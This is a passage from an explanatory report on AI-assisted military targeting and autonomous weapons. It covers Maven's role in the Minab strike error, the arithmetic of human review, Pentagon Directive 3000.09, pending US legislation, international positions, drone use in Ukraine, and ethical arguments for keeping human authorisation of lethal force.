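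Surveys of attitudes are weaker evidence of what people would do. Kahn and colleagues cite work by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow suggesting that some military groups trust AI in theory but take a conservative view of how the armed forces should use and oversee it. Someone who holds that view may still accept a bad recommendation at the end of a long shift. AI errors can be hard to notice because, as Kahn and colleagues write, they are often plausible but false outputs rather than obvious failures. A convincing but false summary of a target may therefore be more dangerous than a garbled one.

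Research outside the military also gives reason to doubt that adding a person always improves decisions. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. The losses appeared in decision-making tasks. Combinations tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

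In the old Pentagon figures, analysts were much better than Maven at recognising objects, so their review should have helped. If the software has since overtaken them, a reviewer who relies on the same images could make its results worse by rejecting correct detections. A reviewer with information the software lacks is more likely to improve them. The meta-analysis also measured overall performance, so we can learn little from it about rare and disastrous errors such as bombing a school.

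### What an approval is worth

The value of a review depends on two rates. The catch rate is the share of wrong proposals that the reviewer rejects, and the false-rejection rate is the share of sound proposals that the reviewer rejects by mistake. Together they change the odds that a target is wrong:

odds after approval = odds before approval × (1 − catch rate) ÷ (1 − false-rejection rate)

The table applies this to 100 proposals, of which 10 are wrong. In every row with a reviewer, the reviewer rejects 5 per cent of the 90 sound proposals and so approves 85.5 on average. All the figures are invented for illustration.

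| Reviewer | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody; every proposal goes ahead | 10 | 10% |
| Rejects 5% of proposals at random | 9.5 | 10% |
| Catches 20% of the errors | 8 | 8.6% |
| Notices 80% of the errors but refuses only half of those | 6 | 6.6% |
| Catches 80% of the errors with the help of independent evidence | 2 | 2.3% |

A reviewer who rejects targets at random does not improve accuracy, however many refusals they record. One who catches a fifth of the errors improves it only slightly. An inspector who saw only the approval rates would have trouble telling a good reviewer from a bad one, because the reviewer in the third row approves about 94 per cent of proposals and the one in the last row about 88 per cent.

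Adding a second reviewer of the same quality helps little. If two people each catch 20 per cent of the errors, make their mistakes independently and must both approve, 7.3 per cent of the approved targets are still wrong. That figure is optimistic because two people who read the same outdated record will probably miss the same error. Requiring many approvals can therefore make the process look much safer than it is.

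The number of proposals also matters. Kahn and colleagues write that targeting aids were a key part of how the United States attacked thousands of Iranian targets in a short period. Suppose an aid raises the number of proposals from 100 to 1,000, and 10 per cent are wrong in both cases. A reviewer who catches only 20 per cent of the errors in the shorter list lets through eight wrong targets. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the errors in the longer list lets through 20. More people may therefore die by mistake even though the error rate has fallen.

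### What a real check needs

A reviewer needs enough time to check each proposal. If a proper check takes half an hour, 20 people working ten-hour shifts can complete 400 checks a day. If the software proposes 1,000 targets a day, they have 12 minutes for each. They can skip some proposals, check all of them badly or make the commander wait. A headquarters that bought the software for its speed will be under pressure not to wait, so it should work out in advance how many targets its staff can review properly and limit the list to that number.

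More time to review a target helps little unless the reviewer has separate information to check it against. At Minab, the record was wrong, so reading it more carefully would have confirmed the mistake. A recent satellite image or a public map could have given the reviewer reason to doubt it. Sources vary in how independent they are, and three reports that all draw on the same old database amount to one piece of evidence. The reviewer needs to know where each item came from and how old it is, which a single confidence score does not show.

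Reviewers also need the authority to refuse. In the table, someone who notices 80 per cent of the errors but acts on only half of those is little better than someone who misses most of them. A junior analyst may hesitate to hold up a strike that a general is waiting for. If CNN's sources are right about the ignored alerts, Minab was partly a failure of this kind, because there was a warning but it could not stop the process. One remedy is to reverse the default, so that a target based on old intelligence stays off the list until someone confirms it in a signed record.

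Commanders need to know the error rates of both the software and the reviewers. If a reviewer catches 80 per cent of errors, about 0.2 per cent of approved targets will be wrong when 1 per cent of the proposals were wrong, but about 8 per cent will be wrong when 30 per cent were. A review that is more than adequate for the first list can therefore be dangerously weak for the second. The error rate also varies with the target and the conditions, so a rate measured on tanks in open desert is a poor guide to the rate for buildings in a town.

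Measuring these rates is difficult because a strike often destroys the evidence of whether the target was right. The catch rate is easier to measure. Staff could plant proposals they know are wrong, block any actual strike on them, and count how many the reviewers refuse. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray pictures of bags. The test has to be fairly large. If reviewers refuse eight of ten planted errors, their true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, but refusing 80 out of 100 narrows the range to between 71 and 87 per cent.

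### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

Romeo and Conti recommend making people verify the advice for themselves, which is the best-supported measure. Explanations alone are less promising. Kahn and colleagues add that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Asking reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the recommendation is a plausible way to do this. Because everyone in the aircraft experiments recorded a judgement first, the results cannot show how much it helped. It also works only if reviewers have evidence to judge from, since a person who sees only the target's name and the software's score would be guessing.

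The evidence for training is mixed. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from military education and experience with AI, but in the older automation-bias experiments training reduced only some errors, and neither pairing people nor making them accountable helped significantly. Armed forces should therefore measure how each of these measures affects the share of errors people catch before counting it as a safeguard.

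After Minab, the military changed Maven. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has also added more open-source information and tightened the procedures for reviewing planned targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets but missed a note saying one was a school* reports that some targeting experts have suggested automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and sending any mismatch to a person.

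The open-source information is probably the most valuable of these changes because it can contradict the military's own records. Software is well suited to this comparison because it can check every target on a long list against a map without tiring. But The Yeshiva World also reports that Maven still cannot correct the authoritative databases by itself. If nobody corrects the record after an alert, the same building can reappear as a target in the next plan.

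No results have been published for any of these changes. In a direct test, two groups of officers would review old target files, including some that analysts later found to be wrong, under the time pressure of a real campaign. One group would use the original version of Maven and the other the new one. Researchers would compare how many wrong targets each group approved, to see whether the new alerts help, and how many sound targets each group rejected, to see whether the alerts also cause mistakes. If officers dismissed the new alerts as readily as they reportedly dismissed the old ones, the military would need to change who can stop a strike before adding more warnings.

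## Do the rules require a person to approve each use of lethal force?

US policy does not require a person to approve each use of lethal force. It requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". A commander can meet that standard by approving a single shot or by switching on a weapon that then finds its own targets.

Pentagon officials often describe the department's autonomous weapons policy as stricter than it is. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required "a human within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* quotes him and calls him "simply wrong". In June 2026 a Defense Department official said that, under the policy, "a human operator has always been in the loop", as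 quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

Such statements are accurate only if "in the loop" includes the person who switches the weapon on. By that measure, a Patriot battery in automatic mode and a drone that someone sends out to look for tanks both have a human in the loop, even though no one approves each attack.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and rewrote it in January 2023. The new version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), never uses the phrase "human in the loop". Its main rule is that weapons must be designed to allow appropriate human judgement. The armed services must also certify that operators are trained to exercise that judgement, and commanders may use a weapon only in ways that fit its testing and approval.

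The directive does not define "appropriate". US diplomats said at UN talks in 2018 that no single level of judgement suits every weapon and situation. That is reasonable, because a rule loose enough for missile defence would be far too loose for a strike that staff have a week to plan. But without a definition, an officer who approves every shot and one who leaves a weapon running all night could both claim to have met the standard, and outsiders have no written threshold for judging either claim.

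Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it selects the target itself, even if an operator is watching and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. It may still find and track targets, suggest them to the operator, time the shot and steer itself to the target.

A "specific group" means, for example, a particular formation of tanks, not every tank of a certain model. A missile is semi-autonomous if an officer sends it against a column that a scout has just reported. The same missile is autonomous if the officer sends it into the same valley to destroy any T-72 it finds, even though it may hit the same tank.

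Missiles that lock on after launch are a borderline case. They count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the chance that the seeker will detect only the targets the operator selected. Their classification therefore depends partly on how people use them, and the tactics can fail, as they did when a Patriot interceptor's seeker found a friendly F/A-18 in 2003.

### Which weapons need senior approval

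Most autonomous weapons need approval twice. Before formal development, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve the weapon. Before it enters service, approval is needed again, with the under secretary for acquisition replacing the one for research. These officials check that the design leaves enough room for human judgement and accounts for risks to people and things that are not targets. They also check that the weapon will finish an attack within the intended time and area or, if it can't, will stop or request an operator's input. A substantial change to the algorithms, the kinds of target or the expected surroundings requires a new review.

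The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review. The examples in the table are illustrations.

| Weapon | Category | Senior review? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drone that homes in on a truck its pilot has marked | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Gun that automatically defends a crewed ship against missiles | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
| The same gun on an uncrewed ship | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No |
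| Jammer that automatically disables drones | Autonomous, but non-lethal | No |
| Drone that searches an area for any enemy tank | Autonomous | Yes |
| Drone that searches an area for enemy soldiers | Autonomous | Yes |

Only the first of these weapons depends on a person to select each target. The directive does not require a person to approve each attack by the other five, and it does not forbid even the drone that hunts soldiers. Three senior officials would have to approve that drone twice, but a commander could then send it out without approving each attack.

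The exemption for operator-supervised defence covers ships and bases with people on them, against attacks that leave little time to respond or arrive in large numbers. It makes practical sense because approval can take longer than a missile's flight. The exemption applies only to weapons that target materiel, or equipment. This limit doesn't necessarily keep people out of danger, because the military's definition of materiel includes aircraft and makes no exception for those with crews. A Patriot battery that mistook another friendly jet for a missile could be operating within the exemption.

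Operators also have less control over some "operator-supervised" weapons than the term implies. They must be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", but a Phalanx gun may do that damage with its first burst, before its crew can switch it off.

Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's other requirements, including realistic testing and a legal review. One of these rules addresses mode confusion by requiring a weapon's controls to show clearly which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will perform by itself. Controls like that might have prevented the accidental Patriot launch that hit the F/A-18.

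### How much the review restrains the Pentagon

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The standard of human judgement still applies, but nobody outside the programme has to confirm that the weapon meets it. The directive also does not cover mines, cyber weapons or any system that is not itself a weapon, such as the targeting aid Maven.

The review may not have restrained anyone in its first ten years or so. Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy, confirmed before the 2023 rewrite that no part of the department had yet triggered the review, according to FedScoop's *Pentagon’s autonomous weapon rules might be in for a revamp*. Perhaps nobody was building a weapon that needed it, or developers may have kept their designs within the exemptions, in which case the review worked as a deterrent. The public record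 does not show which explanation is right, and little more has become public since. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop (2023) that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

In October 2026, a congressional watchdog found that AI weapons and projects do not always closely follow the Pentagon's AI guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Those guidelines are broader than the directive's review, but the finding is still a reason not to assume that developers always follow written policy.

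### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. CSIS notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision schedule before.

The memorandum offers little guidance on what the new directive should require of people. It mentions "human oversight" only once, where it says competitors neglect it. It requires AI systems to be controllable, which it defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A human on the loop would meet that definition without approving any use of force. The memorandum also says "undue bureaucracy" under earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI, so the senior review is an obvious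 candidate for cuts, although it also calls for rigorous testing.

Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth a week later to ask how the Pentagon would limit the risks if the rewrite shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgement. Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 version, told NOTUS he was less worried because he trusted the military to insist on reliable weapons. He is probably right that no commander wants a weapon that fails, but a reliable weapon can still operate without a person deciding whom it kills. Horowitz himself wants Congress to require by law that a person make that decision.

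Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CSIS would go further and treat the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which might bring targeting software such as Maven under the directive.

The Pentagon appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. It may have missed the date, or it may have issued new guidance without releasing it. For now, the 2023 text is the best public guide to US policy. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is moving ahead with plans to expand its use of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the new command to begin operating.

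### What Congress may write into law

The directive is internal policy, which a defence secretary can change. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee voted to put much of it into law through the annual defence bill. Under the text described by Liang (2026) in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon would have to "ensure personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment", which is a stronger duty than designing weapons that make judgement possible. Commanders and operators would also have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Senator Mark Kelly championed this responsibility requirement, according to O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*.

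The committee's text is more specific than the directive about what this involves. Operators must be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon must record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would also keep a database of failures and near misses. Its testing office would check that weapons work in realistic conditions, but the Pentagon's budget request for the year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

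All of these requirements describe a human on the loop. The bill would not require a person to approve each shot, and it still does not define "appropriate" precisely. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, so it was not trying to stop autonomous weapons.

Nuclear weapons are the exception. The bill would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". This would turn an existing commitment into law. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human in the loop for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use, and in 2024 the US and Chinese presidents agreed that people should control the decision to use such weapons. But the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's separate proposal to ban the use of AI to choose nuclear targets, so a president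 could make the final decision personally while relying on AI for the list of targets.

The House committee's version was shorter and deferred more to the Pentagon, but it went further in one way: it would have the Pentagon extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The directive would then cover the kind of software that helped plan strikes on Iran, which it does not cover now.

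None of this was law when *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (Carter, 2026) summarised the bill on 9 December 2026. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version, while the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). On 8 December, the House committee released what *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (Smith, 2026) calls the final version. *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (Aviation Week, 2026) reports that the House and the Senate each released a version that day. Negotiators may have changed or dropped the June provisions. The new text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (House of Representatives, 2026), also promotes automation in places, for example with standards for autonomous weapons that shoot down small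 drones.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tried to set a stricter limit by contract. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered that suppliers accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon took what Liang calls unprecedented coercive action, designating the company a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a danger to security.

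In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

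Directive 3000.09 permits fully autonomous weapons that pass review, so Anthropic was asking for more than US policy requires. The dispute was therefore also about who may set the limit. NSPM-11 firmly supports the government's position by directing agencies to make sure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system the armed forces depend on.

### Positions abroad

Britain, China, Russia and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, disagree about autonomous weapons, but none of them demands that a person approve every shot. Many states and campaigners want a standard of meaningful human control, under which people must understand and direct each use of force well enough to answer for it. Even this standard could allow a person to authorise a series of shots in advance, within tight enough limits.

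The British standard combines several of these phrases. The Cove, a professional site of the Australian Army, quotes a 2024 Ministry of Defence publication that calls for "appropriate human oversight" and a broader policy that refers to "meaningful human control… through context-appropriate human involvement". The practical difference from the American standard may be small, although the second British phrase sounds stricter. If the amount of involvement required depends on context, a British commander might also meet the standard by setting limits beforehand.

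China has called for a ban on a very narrow class of autonomous weapon. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, it listed five features of an "unacceptable" one: it is lethal, no person controls it at any point in its operation, nobody can stop it once it has started, it kills indiscriminately, and it learns to do things its makers did not expect. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, one with an off switch would be acceptable. Few armed forces would want a weapon they could not stop, so such a ban would restrict China very little.

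Russia argues that the existing law of war is enough, and has resisted new binding rules. In December 2024 it was one of three countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, which 166 supported.

The ICRC takes the strictest of the four positions. Since 2021 it has asked states to ban autonomous weapons that target people, as well as those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. It would allow other autonomous weapons if people supervise them and can switch them off, with limits on their targets, on where and how long they operate, and on their use near civilians. Both this proposal and the US directive could allow a gun that defends a warship against missiles. After a review, the Pentagon could also approve a drone that searches for enemy soldiers, but the ICRC would prohibit it.

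Governments have discussed these questions at UN meetings in Geneva for 13 years. By 2025 the expert group there had a draft text that called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which combines the term the US prefers, "judgement", with the one campaigners prefer, "control". That September, 42 states said the draft was ready as a basis for negotiations.

No international treaty currently specifically requires a person to approve an attack by an autonomous weapon. On 21 November 2026, governments in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on these weapons, but they have not decided whether the rules will be binding. Experts have two years to draft a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement.

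### Have drones in Ukraine killed people without approval?

With most AI-guided drones in Ukraine, a pilot marks the target and the software only completes the attack, so their use does not show whether the rules require a person to approve each attack. Under the Pentagon's definitions, these drones are semi-autonomous. A smaller number of reports describe drones that choose a target by themselves.

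The most direct claim of attacks without a human operator came from the Ukrainian company that makes the Saker Scout drone. In October 2023 David Hambling reported in New Scientist that, according to the company, the drone had already carried out such attacks on a small scale and could recognise 64 types of Russian military object, such as tanks. If this is true, the drone was a fully autonomous weapon system, and it could have killed people inside vehicles that no person had selected as targets. But the evidence is a statement from the company that sells the drone. The report did not document a particular death, and the targets were vehicles rather than individual soldiers.

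The main evidence about Russia comes from its enemy, Ukraine. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence agency described a Russian attack drone, the V2U, that it said could search for and select targets with AI. Ukrainian specialists had examined the drone's parts, which included a small computer that could run image-recognition software. The parts are fairly good evidence of what the drone might be able to do, but they do not establish whether it selected the target in any particular attack, since a drone with the same parts could also be set to attack only targets chosen by a person.

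Drones that coordinate among themselves are a less clear case. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that a Ukrainian unit had used software from the company Swarmer more than 100 times, typically with one reconnaissance drone and two that carried small bombs. Soldiers set the target, and the software determined when to strike and which drone would do it. The report is better supported than the Saker claim because it draws on soldiers who used the system as well as on its maker, but it is a weaker example of killing without approval because a person chose the target.

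These reports make it plausible that drones in Ukraine have killed people whom nobody individually selected, but none of them proves it. They also seem to conflict with CSIS's 2026 judgement that no one had fielded a drone that handles a whole mission by itself. The reports and CSIS could both be right if a drone chose a target during an attack that people had otherwise planned and launched.

Better evidence would be hard to get because the drone usually destroys itself, and a video of the explosion looks the same whether or not someone approved the attack. An investigator would need the drone's software and settings, a record of its radio link and the crew's testimony. A manufacturer may exaggerate what its product can do, and a soldier who let a drone choose whom to attack has reason to keep quiet. The target records that the Senate committee wants would help settle such cases for American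 weapons if the Pentagon let investigators see them.

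## Why keep human authorisation for killing if machines may be more accurate?

US policy lets commanders deploy weapons that choose their own targets, so people who want a human to authorise killing need reasons beyond the current rules. They commonly give five. The law of war calls for judgement in context, someone must be accountable for each death, and many people think a machine's decision to kill violates the victim's dignity. Weapons that do well in tests may also fail in battle, and commanders need to control escalation.

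Some of these reasons would weaken if machines improved. The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) follows the Red Cross in separating objections based on the limits of technology from those that would apply even to a perfect machine. Policy based on today's limits can quickly become outdated, and CNAS's *Human judgment and lethal decision-making in war* (2018) raised this problem about proposals for a ban.

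### Judgement and the law of war

The legal argument rests on the duties to tell fighters from civilians, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military advantage and take precautions such as verifying the target. These duties require interpreting the particular situation. Proponents argue that people must do this because machines cannot do it well enough. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) says that autonomous weapons would miss subtle clues to what people intend.

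The rules on when a civilian may be treated as a fighter are hard to turn into code. As Sharkey explains in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), Red Cross guidance sets three conditions. The person's actions must do enough harm to military operations, cause that harm directly, and be meant to help one side against the other. A man loading a crate onto a lorry may meet all three or none, depending on what is in the crate and whom he is helping.

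Sharkey also describes an easy and a hard version of the proportionality problem. Software could plausibly solve the easy one, which is choosing the bomb that would kill the fewest children near a school. The hard one is deciding whether the target justifies any attack there.

The argument for human authorisation is weakest where it relies on what machines cannot do. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, wrote that a machine might comply with the law if it only returned fire on a traditional battlefield, but not if it had to tell a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. A frightened soldier who is unsure about a stranger may shoot to survive, whereas a robot could move closer and wait to see whether the stranger fires. If the robot made fewer mistakes, using it would seem to better serve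 the law's aim of protecting civilians.

Asaro (2012) argues in *On banning autonomous weapon systems* that accuracy is not enough, because the law presupposes a human decision. He says people have a duty to determine that lethal force is legitimate "in each and every case". Similarly, even if software could predict verdicts perfectly, a defendant judged by it would not have had a trial.

Asaro wants a new treaty partly because no existing one states this duty for weapons, however attractive the trial analogy is. "Each case" also need not mean each shot, because the existing duty of precaution falls on those who plan or decide on an attack, and one attack can include many shots.

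### Who answers for a wrongful death?

The philosopher Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The aircraft has not malfunctioned, and a human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime. Sparrow argues that no court could fairly try anyone for the aircraft's attack.

When a machine that learns from experience makes a choice, its programmers could not have predicted it, and the commander who ordered the mission did not control it. The machine cannot be held responsible either, because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can bear responsibility for the deaths in it. An army should therefore not use a weapon that regularly leaves nobody responsible.

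Sparrow compares the weapon to a child soldier, who makes real choices but cannot bear full responsibility for them. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, respond that a warlord who arms children is responsible for the people they kill. They argue that an officer who gives a lethal task to a machine that is not competent to do it is responsible in the same way.

They then compare the weapon to a bridge. Regulators decide how reliable a bridge must be, engineers build it to that standard, and drivers keep to the weight limit. If everyone does this and a once-in-300-years flood still destroys the bridge, nobody is to blame for the deaths. Similarly, a robot could kill some civilians without anyone being to blame, provided it puts enemy civilians at less risk than an all-human force would and that risk is as low as the technology allows.

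They also ask whether the risk is shared fairly, using imaginary policies for a population of 20 million:

| Policy | Each person's risk of death | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| Equal reduction | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| Sacrifice of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
| Unequal reduction | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

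Sacrificing a minority saves more lives than the equal reduction, but it makes a million people five times less safe than before. Simpson and Müller think good military robots would resemble the unequal reduction. The army that owns them would gain most because its soldiers would stay at home, but enemy civilians would also be safer.

This answers Sparrow convincingly in principle, but in practice it depends on showing that the robots reduce the risk to civilians, which Simpson and Müller call a deep and difficult question. The comparison also needs to cover more than one battle. Heyns warns that governments may go to war more readily when they risk no soldiers. If a weapon halves civilian deaths per operation but governments then launch twice as many operations, the total number of civilian deaths stays the same.

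Blame may also fall on the wrong person. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses the term for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely controlled, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, operators shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor, because they thought there was too much water. Press reports blamed human error, although the operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water and had to infer its level from another tank.

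An army could use human approval to shift blame onto a soldier who, with one screen and ten seconds to decide, has little effect on what the weapon does. Elish's warning is therefore as much an argument against nominal approval as against autonomous weapons. Sparrow similarly notes that if a pilot fires because a computer has labelled an aircraft as hostile, it is unclear how much of the responsibility is the pilot's.

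Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, describes how a Russian drone with experimental AI guidance killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station but had no link to it in flight. The drone failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz thinks commanders are unlikely to face prosecution for unforeseeable deaths like these, because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack.

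This case fits Simpson and Müller's account better than Sparrow's. The drone seems to have steered badly rather than chosen a victim, and the people who sent an experimental weapon to a filling station can be held responsible for that choice, as gunners can for a shell that falls short. But someone has to enforce that responsibility, and Heyns suggested naming the responsible people in advance and reviewing recordings after every lethal use. Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command already provides a way to share responsibility.

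### Dignity

Heyns would object to letting a machine decide to kill even if it obeyed the law perfectly and a named officer answered for everything it did. He thinks a person has to make that decision and bear its moral burden, even when the target is an enemy soldier. He argues that a machine cannot do this because it has no morality and is not mortal, and that letting it decide treats people like pests. He calls this an overriding consideration, so a better safety record would not outweigh it. Asaro also thinks that such killing violates human dignity, and Human Rights Watch adds that the machine could not understand or respect the value of the life it ended.

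Critics reply that ordinary weapons don't understand the value of life either. Sparrow (2016), in *Robots and respect*, argues that autonomous weapons face a serious moral objection, based on the respect that fighters owe even their enemies. A published response with the same main title, *Robots and Respect* (2016), calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Artillery shells can't show respect, and the gunners who fire them may never learn who died. Sharkey supports a ban but concedes much of this point. She concludes that autonomous weapons can offend dignity in several ways, that other weapons do so too, and that campaigners should not rely on the dignity argument alone.

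The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller makes a different objection, that the argument treats machines as if they made decisions the way people do. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (2025) replies that the moral change comes from putting a machine in a role that used to depend on human judgement, whether or not the machine makes decisions as people do.

That answer works against Heller but not against the example of the shell, since gunners also kill people they have not individually considered. Mercy is a better reason to treat the machine differently. A soldier who can see an enemy may decide not to shoot even when the law allows it, and Heyns fears losing this capacity for "grace and compassion". A robot programmed to meet the legal minimum would never spare anyone the law allowed it to kill. But this argument is much stronger for a rifleman's decision than for that of an officer who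 approves names on a list.

If the machine would kill fewer civilians, requiring a human decision on grounds of dignity means accepting more deaths for a principle that the victims might not share. No experiment can settle whether that is right. The dignity argument seems strongest for weapons that target people, and it hardly applies to a gun that shoots down missiles.

### When good test results do not last

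A weapon's measured error rate applies only to conditions like those in the test. War produces conditions that nobody tested, and the enemy creates some of them on purpose. A weapon that is more accurate than people in tests may be less accurate than they are in battle, so a person should be able to keep it from firing.

In *Controlling armed robots*, a 2011 letter in Armed Forces Journal, Hawley blames the Patriot shootings mainly on this kind of brittleness, "an inability to reliably handle unusual or ambiguous problems". In 2019, Cummings gave a civilian example of image-recognition software that could identify a school bus in its normal position but not when it lay at an odd angle, as vehicles on battlefields often do. Such software has improved greatly since then, but better performance on known oddities does not guarantee that it will handle new ones well.

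How much this matters depends on how often the unfamiliar occurs:

overall error rate = (1 − u) × error rate in familiar conditions + u × error rate in unfamiliar conditions

Suppose a weapon errs in 1 per cent of attacks in familiar conditions and 20 per cent in unfamiliar ones, while a soldier errs in 5 and 10 per cent respectively. The weapon makes fewer errors overall as long as less than about 29 per cent of attacks take place in unfamiliar conditions. If one attack in ten does, the weapon's error rate is 2.9 per cent and the soldier's is 5.5 per cent. If half do, the rates are 10.5 and 7.5 per cent. An enemy who discovers what makes the weapon err will try to create those conditions more often, so the weapon's advantage may shrink during a war.

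Machines running the same program also make the same mistakes. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong target, and their errors are independent, about ten will do so, and the chance of more than 20 is below one in 500. If 1,000 drones instead share a program with a 1 per cent chance of containing a fault that sends them all to the wrong target, the average is still ten wrong attacks, but there is a 1 per cent chance of 1,000.

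People can share a fault too, as Patriot crews did after the Army had taught them all to trust the system. Engineers can correct a whole fleet with one update, while retraining an army takes years, but the update comes only after somebody has noticed the fault. This is a reason to introduce a weapon a few units at a time and to stop all of them after the first unexplained attack. It is a weaker reason to have a person approve every shot, because people seldom catch rare failures that way.

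### Control over escalation

Commanders use force for political ends, and sometimes the right response to an attack is to do nothing. Asaro warns that weapons that can open fire by themselves could begin or widen a conflict that no leader wanted. He compares this to the stock market's "flash crash" of May 2010, in which automated trading accelerated a fall of about 9 per cent. Sharkey similarly warns that opposing forces' algorithms may interact in ways neither side predicted.

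Suppose two fleets of armed drones are each programmed to answer an attack with a salvo 50% larger than the one they received. The tenth reply would be about 58 times the size of the first salvo. If each reply takes three seconds, the exchange would reach that size in half a minute, before a duty officer could explain the situation to a minister.

Limiting the system to one reply would stop this exchange without anyone approving each shot. People also escalate, and a crew that fears for its life has a reason to fire first that is absent with an uncrewed drone. Controlling escalation therefore does not always require human authorisation.

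But whether to fire the first shot in a tense peace may depend on a negotiation that morning or a promise to an ally, which the weapon's sensors cannot detect. A commander can allow for some of this in advance, but not for news that arrives after the weapon has left. This is one of the better reasons to require a person to decide at the time, at least when no missile is incoming.

Sharkey also describes the danger that swarms able to destroy an opponent's nuclear forces could make a first strike more tempting. Requiring a general to approve every attack would do little about this danger, because the temptation comes from what the swarm can do.

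### The case for letting machines decide

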